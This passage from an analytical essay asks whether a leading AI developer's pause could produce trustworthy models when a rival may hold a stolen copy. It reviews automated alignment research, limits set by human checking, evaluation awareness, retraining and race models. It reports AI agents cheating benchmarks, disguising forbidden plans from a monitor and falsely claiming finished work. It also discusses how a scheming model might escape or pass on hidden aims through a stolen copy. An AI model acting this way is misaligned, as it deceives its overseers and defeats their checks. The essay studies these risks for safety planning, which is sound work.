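2. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that trained on test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluation program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. It disqualified the method if the model had become significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

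For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark score unimproved.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
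| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
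| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held in almost every case under Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Methods that agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over in this way.

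For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

This comparison favors the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts and probably won partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest either. Perhaps more informatively, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose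 their own.

One part of the study comes closer to what a leader would do in a pause. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and training on the best one closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. Anthropic's released version, with its full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced its score, and that audit covered only the same ten failures.

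The second experiment, reported by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerned a single problem. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, which resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

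The winning method carried over less well to other problems. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, small enough to be noise. This was the most effective method according to the summary, but in the full account it is one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues tried only this method and suspect that they applied it badly.

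If methods found on small models often fail on large ones, the leader will have to do much of its research directly on the model it wants to trust, which is slower. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them would need a long run. A five-month pause has room for more than 7,000 half-hour experiments one after another, but only about 50 that take three days each. With enough chips, the leader can run many experiments side by side, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

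Agents cheated in both studies. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. In the earlier experiment, agents changed their answer to one test question at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. The researchers had not foreseen this or the other tricks. They caught the ones they know about because the experiments had clear rules and the agents were not trying very hard to hide.

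Neither study tested work whose quality is hard to score. A version of the August study, more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), states in its limitations section that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a developer would normally do. Scheming, which the leader most needs to rule out, is not among the ten failures, because nobody has a benchmark that a competent schemer would fail.

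### How well AI does research in general

A pause would also involve a lot of ordinary research work, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much of this work the company's agents could do unaided. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

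The average combines very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers probably delegate the tasks they expect agents to complete, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length may well be lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

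Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, which is closer to open-ended research. It drew up tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models in the second round met the employee standard on any task.

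On research tasks, the models showed faults that matter for a pause. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan in which AI systems grade other AI systems' research.

These results are for the models of late 2026, while the leader in the example has a better one that can do almost all of its researchers' work. OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, and Anthropic's best score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. The same weaknesses may therefore not remain by the time a company is ready to pause. Models' abilities may well still be uneven, though, because developers find it easier to train them on work they can score.

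### Research that nobody can easily score

A few months of automated research could leave the leader confident in a misaligned model even if none of the AI systems involved were scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how this could happen. It treats the final product of an alignment programme as a safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. Producing one requires judgements that people get systematically wrong and that have no clear test of success.

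Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute shows about whether the powerful model is aligned.

The results are also hard to combine, because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the leader starts with even odds that its model is scheming, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. That is some fifty times higher, even if every study was done correctly.

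Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in automated research would be harder to spot, because training rewards AI systems for work that reviewers approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Thousands of copies of one model also share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among thousands of people.

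In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, and gave up the idea only after experiments and then relativity. But a leader that wrongly concludes its model is safe may hand over control to it before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often this would happen, and no experiment has measured it in alignment research. They point out that models already produce convincing but false mathematical proofs and oversell unfinished work. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. They see two possible remedies. Developers could train models on research tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, or they could break a hard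 judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Neither remedy yet has a good way to handle pieces of evidence that may all be wrong at once.

AI development suffers much less from this problem. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) points out that AI development has clear measures of success and that a model cannot fake high performance on them. One reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that a developer can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by the money its AI earns, but has to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. If they are right, the same model speeds up the rival's AI development more than the leader's alignment research. Even with five times as many chips, the leader might make less progress than the rival.

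Parts of alignment research could be exceptions. Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, thinks theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. A proof that some training method must fail would be useful even to a leader without a complete solution.

### The limit set by human checking

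Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit the pace of the research. One likely reason is that AI systems would produce far more than people could read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could produce about a trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. People would not need to read most of the output, just as a manager does not need to read every note a colleague makes, but they would depend on AI systems to identify the parts that mattered.

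A simple formula gives a sense of how much this slows the work. Let p be the share of the research that AI can do without waiting for people, measured by how long people would have taken over it. Let k be how many times faster than people the AI does that share (this k is a speed, and has nothing to do with the earlier k for the effect of compute). People do the rest at their normal pace. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

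Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the case for an early handoff, the models might think 50 times as fast as people, so the table uses k = 50. It gives the yield in months of research at the old human pace.

| p | Speedup | Yield of three months | Yield of five months | Yield of three months if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.6 | 14 | 23 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 43 | 72 | 60 |
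| 0.99 | 33.6 | 101 | 168 | 300 |

If people have to do a fifth of the work, making the AI infinitely fast adds only one month of research to what a three-month pause yields. Cutting the human share from a fifth to a twentieth triples the yield. The leader should therefore focus on making research easier to check, and has little reason to train a faster model. For research to run ten times as fast during a pause, as in the roadmap's example, p (the share of the work AI does) must be about 0.92.

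The value of p depends on the kind of research. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent devising them, so p may be high for problems whose solutions can be scored. Checking difficult conceptual work can be nearly as hard as doing it, which would make p low. If p is 0.99 for nine-tenths of the research but 0.5 for a conceptual tenth, the overall speedup drops from 34 to 13, and people spend about 85% of their time on that tenth.

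The figure would be much lower for today's agents. Using OpenAI's 46% as a crude estimate of p gives a speedup of about 1.8. This is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for AI's effect on progress at Anthropic, though the agreement is probably luck.

The formula slightly underestimates the work done because it assumes that people and AI take turns. If people check one project while the models work on another, three months could yield up to 15, 60 and about 150 months of work for the three values of p. But the formula also overestimates the speedup for some experiments, since a week-long training run for a large model will not finish 50 times sooner just because AI designed it faster.

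People can also raise p by checking less. Lermen warns that people tend to stop looking closely after watching an automated process get things right several times. The leader's staff would also be under pressure to check less if they thought a rival was a few months behind. Their measured output would rise, but they would miss more errors.

The case for an early handoff estimated that the leader needs to do 25 to 125 years' worth of human research in three months, a speedup of 100 to 500 times. If AI did 99% of the work (p = 0.99) 50 times as fast as people (k = 50), a three-month pause would yield about eight years' worth, a third of the lower figure. No value of p is enough at k = 50, because the overall speedup can't exceed 50 and the leader needs at least 100. Even with infinitely fast AI, people could do at most 1% of the work to reach the low end of the range, and at most 0.2% to reach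 the high end.

But that range is a guess. If the true ratio were ten, a p of 0.92 would be enough. The guess also covers all the work needed to deal safely with a dangerous rival, much of which the plans leave to AI systems after the handoff. The pause itself only has to produce models trustworthy enough to do the rest, but nobody has a good estimate of how much work that would take either.

### Whether the leader could tell that it had succeeded

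At the end of the pause, the leader must decide whether its model is safe enough for a handoff. The best current example of such a judgment is Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

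METR's reasons offer little reassurance to a leader planning a pause. It agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

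A leader at the roadmap's threshold could not cite limited capability as a reason its model is safe, because the model could automate AI development. It would have to rely on the kind of evidence about alignment that METR found inadequate. Some of that evidence will improve before then, and a pause is partly meant to produce more. Still, METR found the evidence inadequate at a company that has worked on this problem for years.

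Tests are also less informative when the model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests therefore offered very little evidence about how the model would act without that suspicion, though this does not mean that it was misaligned or behaved well only because it suspected a test.

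A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Lermen cites Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which mentioned such a suspicion in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of it in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, so the original tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

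Automated research could help here. When Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model more aware of tests. A leader could use agents to build more realistic tests or better probes. Checking the probes would still be difficult, because the leader needs a case in which it already knows what the model really thinks. Models deliberately built to scheme provide such cases, but a model that became a schemer by accident might have different internals.

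A pause might fail visibly, with tests that keep finding bad behaviour, or it might end with clean results that are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. A visible failure is disappointing but valuable, because the leader learns not to hand off. Misleading clean results are more dangerous than doing no research at all if the leader then trusts a model it would otherwise have restricted.

### Irving's doubts and the value of extra time

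Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies the alignment of superintelligence. He told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he has a more general worry: all the evidence companies have about their methods comes from models still below human level in important respects. He expects something to change when models become better than the people supervising them, and no existing experiment covers that change.

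Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. A team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did fairly well. The team then trained it to write poetry. It remained inoffensive on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems, because its good behaviour had not carried over to poetry.

Sparrow dates from around 2022, and Irving accepts that better models generalise better. He also thinks the companies' mix of character training, AI-assisted supervision and monitoring could work. His main objection is that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Irving says Dario Amodei has been more hopeful since at least 2019 and expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt says basic methods of using AI to supervise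 AI have worked better than expected.

The roadmap partly addresses Irving's worry about the jump. Under it, the leader aligns only models near the threshold, and those models then handle the jump. This makes the leader's task more manageable, but any flaw in the models' judgement would affect how they handled the jump.

Irving still sees a use for a pause of a few months just before a company trains a dangerous model. Besides moving people and chips to safety work, the company could adopt safer training methods that run two to ten times slower, which it could never use in a race. The company would need to have a safer method ready and enough time to use it, but this benefit requires no research breakthrough and does not depend on how quickly people can check the work of AI systems.

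Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, come closest to measuring the overall value of extra time. They are one researcher's judgements, and dividing the difference by the number of months would be a mistake. The first few months probably reduce risk more than the last few, because a company can use them to do the most obvious things it would otherwise skip. The plans also differ in more than time. A world that could agree on Plan A would have governments willing to enforce it, better security and far more people checking the work, while Plan C has only one company and whatever lead it actually holds.

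## What the safety work is worth if the rival finishes first

Even if the five-month pause gives the leader a model that its staff have good reason to trust, the rival may meanwhile have used the stolen copy to build a stronger system. In that case, the leader's research matters only if it changes how the rival's system behaves or helps people defend against it. Some results of a pause can do this better than others.

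| Result of the pause | It keeps its value if |
|---|---|
| A safer version of the leader's model | The model can still help defend against the rival's system |
| Methods for aligning and testing models | The rival learns of them and uses them |
| Findings about the stolen weights | The rival learns of them before it has retrained the model too much |
| Evidence that the model is dangerous | The rival believes it and acts on it |

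### The leader's own model

A leader that has been overtaken may no longer meet Karnofsky's condition for defending the world with safe systems, because its model is weaker than the rival's, though it probably has more chips. Under the moderate assumptions used earlier, the rival ends the pause 2.2 months ahead, with a fifth of the leader's compute. The leader could run about five times as many copies of its model. But if AI has made research ten times as fast, the rival's lead equals nearly two years of research at the old pace, and the extra copies might not make up for that.

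The leader could also try to catch up. If the better model did not speed up the rival's research, the leader at full speed would gain a little over half a month on the rival each month and draw level after about four months. So the safer model is still worth a lot if the rival's system does nothing decisive in those four months.

Some defensive work does not require the strongest model. For example, the leader's AI could find and fix flaws in widely used software, or help governments watch for AI systems that have escaped. But other organisations have to install the fixes before the rival's system attacks, so the leader would have to start this work during the pause, while it still believes it is ahead.

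### What applies to the stolen copy

Competitors normally have different models, so what one company learns about its own may not apply to another's. But if the rival has stolen the leader's model, both have the same weights.

| What the leader has | On an exact copy | After the rival retrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the model's internals | Apply directly | May still apply, but the rival has to check |
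| Test results | Apply directly | Out of date until the rival repeats the tests |
| The tests themselves | Usable | Usable, unless the rival has trained on them |
| Training recipes | Should work about as well as they did for the leader | May need adjusting |

Researchers often read a model's internals by recording its activity on examples of opposite behaviour, such as seeking power and declining it. The difference between the average activity on each set gives a direction they can look for in other situations. The stolen copy would produce the same activity on the same input, so a probe built to detect that direction in the leader's model would work on the copy unchanged.

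Training recipes should also carry over unusually well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) hope that other companies will use Anthropic's alignment methods, but warn that different base models may respond differently. That should be less of a problem for a thief, who starts with the same model. But some of these methods work on a base model, the raw model before a developer trains it to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. A thief who took only the finished model could not repeat that step exactly and might have to wait until its next model to use it.

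The rival also has to apply the recipes itself. It copied the weights a week before the pause, so its copy lacks the improvements the leader made afterwards.

### How much survives retraining

A rival can remove a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that anyone can download, but someone who steals a model can do the same things to it as someone who downloads one. Either can switch off monitors that sit outside the model and, with enough further training, undo the safeguards inside it. *Thomson* (2026), a project on AI under national control, shifted the values of existing models with essentially no loss of ability.

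A rival that only wants a more capable model might leave more of the safety training intact. However, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even harmless training data can weaken safety, and calls this a structural property of fine-tuning. More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on maths or programming and measured 15 aspects of their alignment before and after. When the models learned by imitating example answers, their scores moved by an average of 5 percentage points, and 18 of 60 results clearly changed. When they learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, the average was 1.5 points and only three results clearly changed. Imitation improved scores about as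 often as it worsened them, so a rival that retrained its copy this way could not assume that the leader's results were now too optimistic.

The models' internals changed in a similar way. Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart the averages for opposite behaviours were:

separation kept = distance after training / distance before training

Imitation reduced the separation for refusing harmful requests and for seeking power, while trial and error mostly preserved it. Changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour (0.95 in absolute value for power seeking and 0.57 for coordinating with other AIs), so a rival could use this measure to judge which of the leader's findings were still reliable. It would also have to check that the old direction still separated the two behaviours, since the behaviours can stay equally far apart while the direction between them changes. In *Small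 Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), directions that improved one model's maths mostly also helped related versions of it. This is somewhat encouraging, though the experiment did not cover safety.

A rival trying to automate AI research would probably train its model largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the leader's findings might stay valid for longer than the older research implied. But Elcock and colleagues used a version of this training that penalises a model for straying far from its original behaviour, and a rival in a hurry might drop the penalty. This kind of training can also teach a model to deceive if the scoring has loopholes.

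Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied small models that use simulated tools. Plaut first trained them to avoid harmful actions, then to be more helpful, and calculated how much of the safety gain remained:

share kept = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

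The answer was 84%, but a rival would retrain its copy many times. If every round kept 84% of what was left, about 42% would remain after five rounds and 17% after ten. Nobody has tested whether losses compound like this.

The effects of safety training may last longer if it starts earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AIs to the text from which a model first learned language. The documents made up about 1% of that text. The model made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. After both models had gone through the same later training and were given an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

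Kutasov and colleagues also found that their gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the later training was also aimed at making the model harmless. A rival would mostly train for capabilities, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether alignment from fine-tuning survives such training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky", because some behaviours give way easily while others resist even legitimate instructions to change them.

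The leader's findings are most useful in the rival's first weeks with the model. Once the rival trains a new model from scratch, it may learn very little from findings about the old weights, although the leader's methods could still work on the new model.

### What alignment costs the rival

Whether the rival uses the leader's methods depends largely on how much extra time or compute they need and how much they reduce performance. This burden is called the *alignment tax*. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to bear the tax and finding ways to reduce it. A leader cannot make an unknown rival bear it, but it can use the pause to reduce it.

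If a racing competitor refuses a solution that would slow it down a lot, Greenblatt and Larsen think it will probably end up with a rogue AI. How much delay a rival might accept depends on its lead. If it needs T months to finish at full speed and believes it is L months ahead of everyone else, it can lengthen its schedule by up to a fraction L/T and still expect to finish no later than its competitors. With six months to go, that is about 17% for a one-month lead and 50% for a three-month lead. A rival that thinks it is behind has no room to slow down. A public pause would show a secret rival that it had more time, which might make it more willing to use the leader's methods. It might also use that time to secure its victory.

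Some current methods would fit within these limits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. With the same amount of compute, the model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The documents that Tice and colleagues added lowered average performance on seven ability tests by at most 4 points.

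Plaut's results are less encouraging, because safer models tended to be less helpful across all the training methods. Variation in one trait accounted for 77% of the variation in the other, and training for both at once did not eliminate the tradeoff. Yet some training examples were both safe and helpful, typically because the AI gathered information and offered the user a choice before acting. The tradeoff may therefore come from crude training methods, and better ones might reduce it.

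None of these experiments shows how much ruling out scheming would slow development. The safer training methods Irving has in mind are two to ten times slower, which would be too slow for the rival in either example if training took up most of its time. A leader that thinks theft is likely has reason to prefer a somewhat weaker method that a hurried rival would use over a stronger one that the rival would skip.

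The rival must also want what the method provides. Any developer has reason to want an AI that obeys it and does not deceive it, but a foreign government may have no interest in giving its AI an American company's values. A rival is more likely to adopt methods that let it choose the values. Those methods would also help a hostile government control a very powerful system, so they are worth less to someone who fears that government as much as a rogue AI.

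### Whether a thief would believe the evidence

If the leader finds that its model is scheming, the copy the rival stole was also scheming at the time of the theft. Evidence of the scheming could be worth more than a new training method, because it might persuade the rival to stop.

The rival would have reason to doubt a warning from the leader, who could exaggerate or invent the danger to slow competitors down. Greenblatt and Larsen advise a company that catches its AI scheming to keep records that outsiders can verify, because hostile companies and governments may suspect that it staged the incident.

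A rival that stole the model can repeat the experiment on its own copy instead of relying on records. With the exact inputs and settings, it should see much the same behaviour and internal activity. Other governments and companies could not do this unless the leader gave them access to its model. The rival might still suspect a trick, since a developer can train a model to respond to a secret phrase. It would be more convinced if it could reproduce the behaviour with its own inputs.

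The rival might also accept the evidence and respond in the obvious way, by training the model until the bad behaviour disappears. Kutasov and colleagues tried training on situations much like their own test, which lowered the measured rate of misalignment but did not improve results on separate audits. A rival that did the same might believe it had fixed the problem and carry on. When the leader publishes the evidence, it should therefore explain why this kind of training is inadequate.

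### Publishing to reach an unknown holder

The leader can privately warn the companies and governments it knows about, but not a rival it does not know exists. Anyone who has stolen the model can read a public warning, and the leader would not have to accuse anybody or admit that its model was stolen. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that reveals practically nothing about its contents. Anyone with a copy could then check whether it was the model the warning described.

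Publishing also has drawbacks. Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that alignment research is simply capabilities research that fixes particular faults. If so, each published method would make the rival's AI more useful. This is at least partly true, since a rival would benefit from AI researchers that cheated less, and training can reduce cheating. One of the OpenAI models cheated less on impossible programming tasks after training on well-behaved health conversations. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

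Publishing a test can make it less informative, because future models may learn about it from their training data. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that the models could not recognise them. Publishing evidence of scheming is even riskier. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a company should tell the public about such evidence, but would ideally keep its AI systems from learning that it has caught them. Doing both for long would be hard, and the leader can't control what information reaches the rival's copy.

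Details of a model's internals can also help people remove its safeguards, and announcing a powerful unreleased model alerts other thieves to its existence. The leader could publish evidence of danger and alignment methods that take few resources to apply, but share its best tests and its techniques for getting more work out of the model only with trusted safety institutes. This would keep some useful work from a hidden rival.

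If the leader publishes, it should release each result during the pause, as soon as it has checked it. A report at the end of five months would describe weights that the rival might have retrained many times or replaced. A method published in the second month can still influence the rival's next model. Early publication leaves less time to find mistakes, though, and a false alarm would make later warnings less credible.

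### Letting oneself be overtaken

A leader could also deliberately give up first place, which Clymer calls self-destruction. In Greenblatt and Larsen's version, the leader would export its safety work to whoever ends up handing control to AI.

If the rival has secretly stolen the leader's model, the case for pausing is stronger in one way. A leader that would lose anyway gives up less by stopping, and its safety research applies to the model the rival started from. A leader that expects to be overtaken and plans for it will also have prepared its methods for others to use, while one that loses unexpectedly may have published nothing.

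But the likely winner would then be a project that stole a model and does little safety work. Greenblatt and Larsen question whether competitors would use exported safety methods, and their doubts apply especially to such a project. They also warn that this argument can be self-serving for a company that wants to stay ahead. Decker objects that slowing down lets others catch up, and companies may then take risks to outpace each other, so he would prefer a monopoly. That objection is weaker after a theft, because the leader has already lost its monopoly on the model.

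Being overtaken would be easier to accept if the winner were a known competitor that had agreed to use the leader's methods, but the leader cannot make such an agreement with a secret rival. It can only publish its work and hope the rival uses it. This is a poor option unless the methods take few resources to use and the rival already worries about losing control of its AI.

### Two projects that depend on one schemer

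If the leader's model is scheming, two projects now depend on it. Two separately trained models would give the world some protection, because one might be aligned even if the other was not. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of being a schemer. The chance that both are schemers is 9% if the risks are independent, but 30% if the projects use the same weights. Sharing weights does lower the chance that at least one project has a schemer, from 51% to 30%. But if the shared model is a schemer, neither project has a trustworthy AI to help contain the other's.

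Theft also helps a scheming model. Greenblatt and Larsen give escape a lower priority than sabotage inside the company, partly because an escaped model would need to find a lot of compute or work with another AI project. The stolen copy already has both, and may be running on hundreds of thousands of chips. The rival may also ask it to design its own successor, which would give it a chance to pass on its aims. Copies of the same model may well share those aims, so a copy that notices the leader watching it closely could behave well and rely on the stolen copy to pursue them.

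The rival's retraining might not remove the flaw. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that a little hostile training can undo a model's safety training, whereas hidden bad behaviour that researchers had planted survived several kinds of safety training. A naturally scheming model might differ from those test cases, and Greenblatt and Larsen note that distillation seems to remove many planted behaviours. But the rival could plausibly undo the model's good behaviour while leaving its hidden aims in place.

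If the leader discovers the scheming and stops using the model, the rival's copy will keep running. The discovery will protect people from that copy only if the rival hears of it and believes it, or if someone else can stop the rival.

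## How long to pause when theft cannot be ruled out

A leader has to decide how long to pause without knowing whether a rival has its model. Economists have long studied races between competitors that are unsure about each other, and some researchers have applied their methods to AI. These models do not cover hidden theft, but they show how beliefs about who is ahead affect the risks competitors take.

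### Models of races under uncertainty

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

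Armstrong and colleagues worked out the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. For two teams with e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 52% | 42% |

The larger μ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. Teams are safest when they know nothing about skill, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When everybody's skill is public, the best team sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

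Hidden theft fits none of the three rows because the thief knows both positions, while the leader knows its own and is wrong about the thief's. Suppose e is 1 and the leader believes it is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, but a theft has made the two equal. The thief can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which leads to disaster about 60% of the time. If both had known they were equal, they would have cut safety to zero and disaster would have been certain. The leader's ignorance therefore makes disaster less likely in this model, but it also lets the thief win.

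The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They consider two states, and a state whose score is higher by some lead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and if m is very large, the higher score almost always wins. A state with a lead of 0.4 would win 69% of the time if m were 2 and 92% if m were 6.

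More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage is worth a bigger risk. States that learn they are far apart in skill compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of both states' skill was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6, and more dangerous above that.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar curve to compare racing with a moratorium. In its model, racers give up 15% of their safety for speed. If its measure of technological uncertainty is 0.15, a leader that pauses with a lead of 0.4 beats a racing rival 84% of the time. If a theft has secretly reduced that lead to zero, the leader beats the rival 27% of the time.

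A state can also overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. A leader that races because it wrongly suspects theft would repeat that error. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage out of their model but suggest adding it, noting that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

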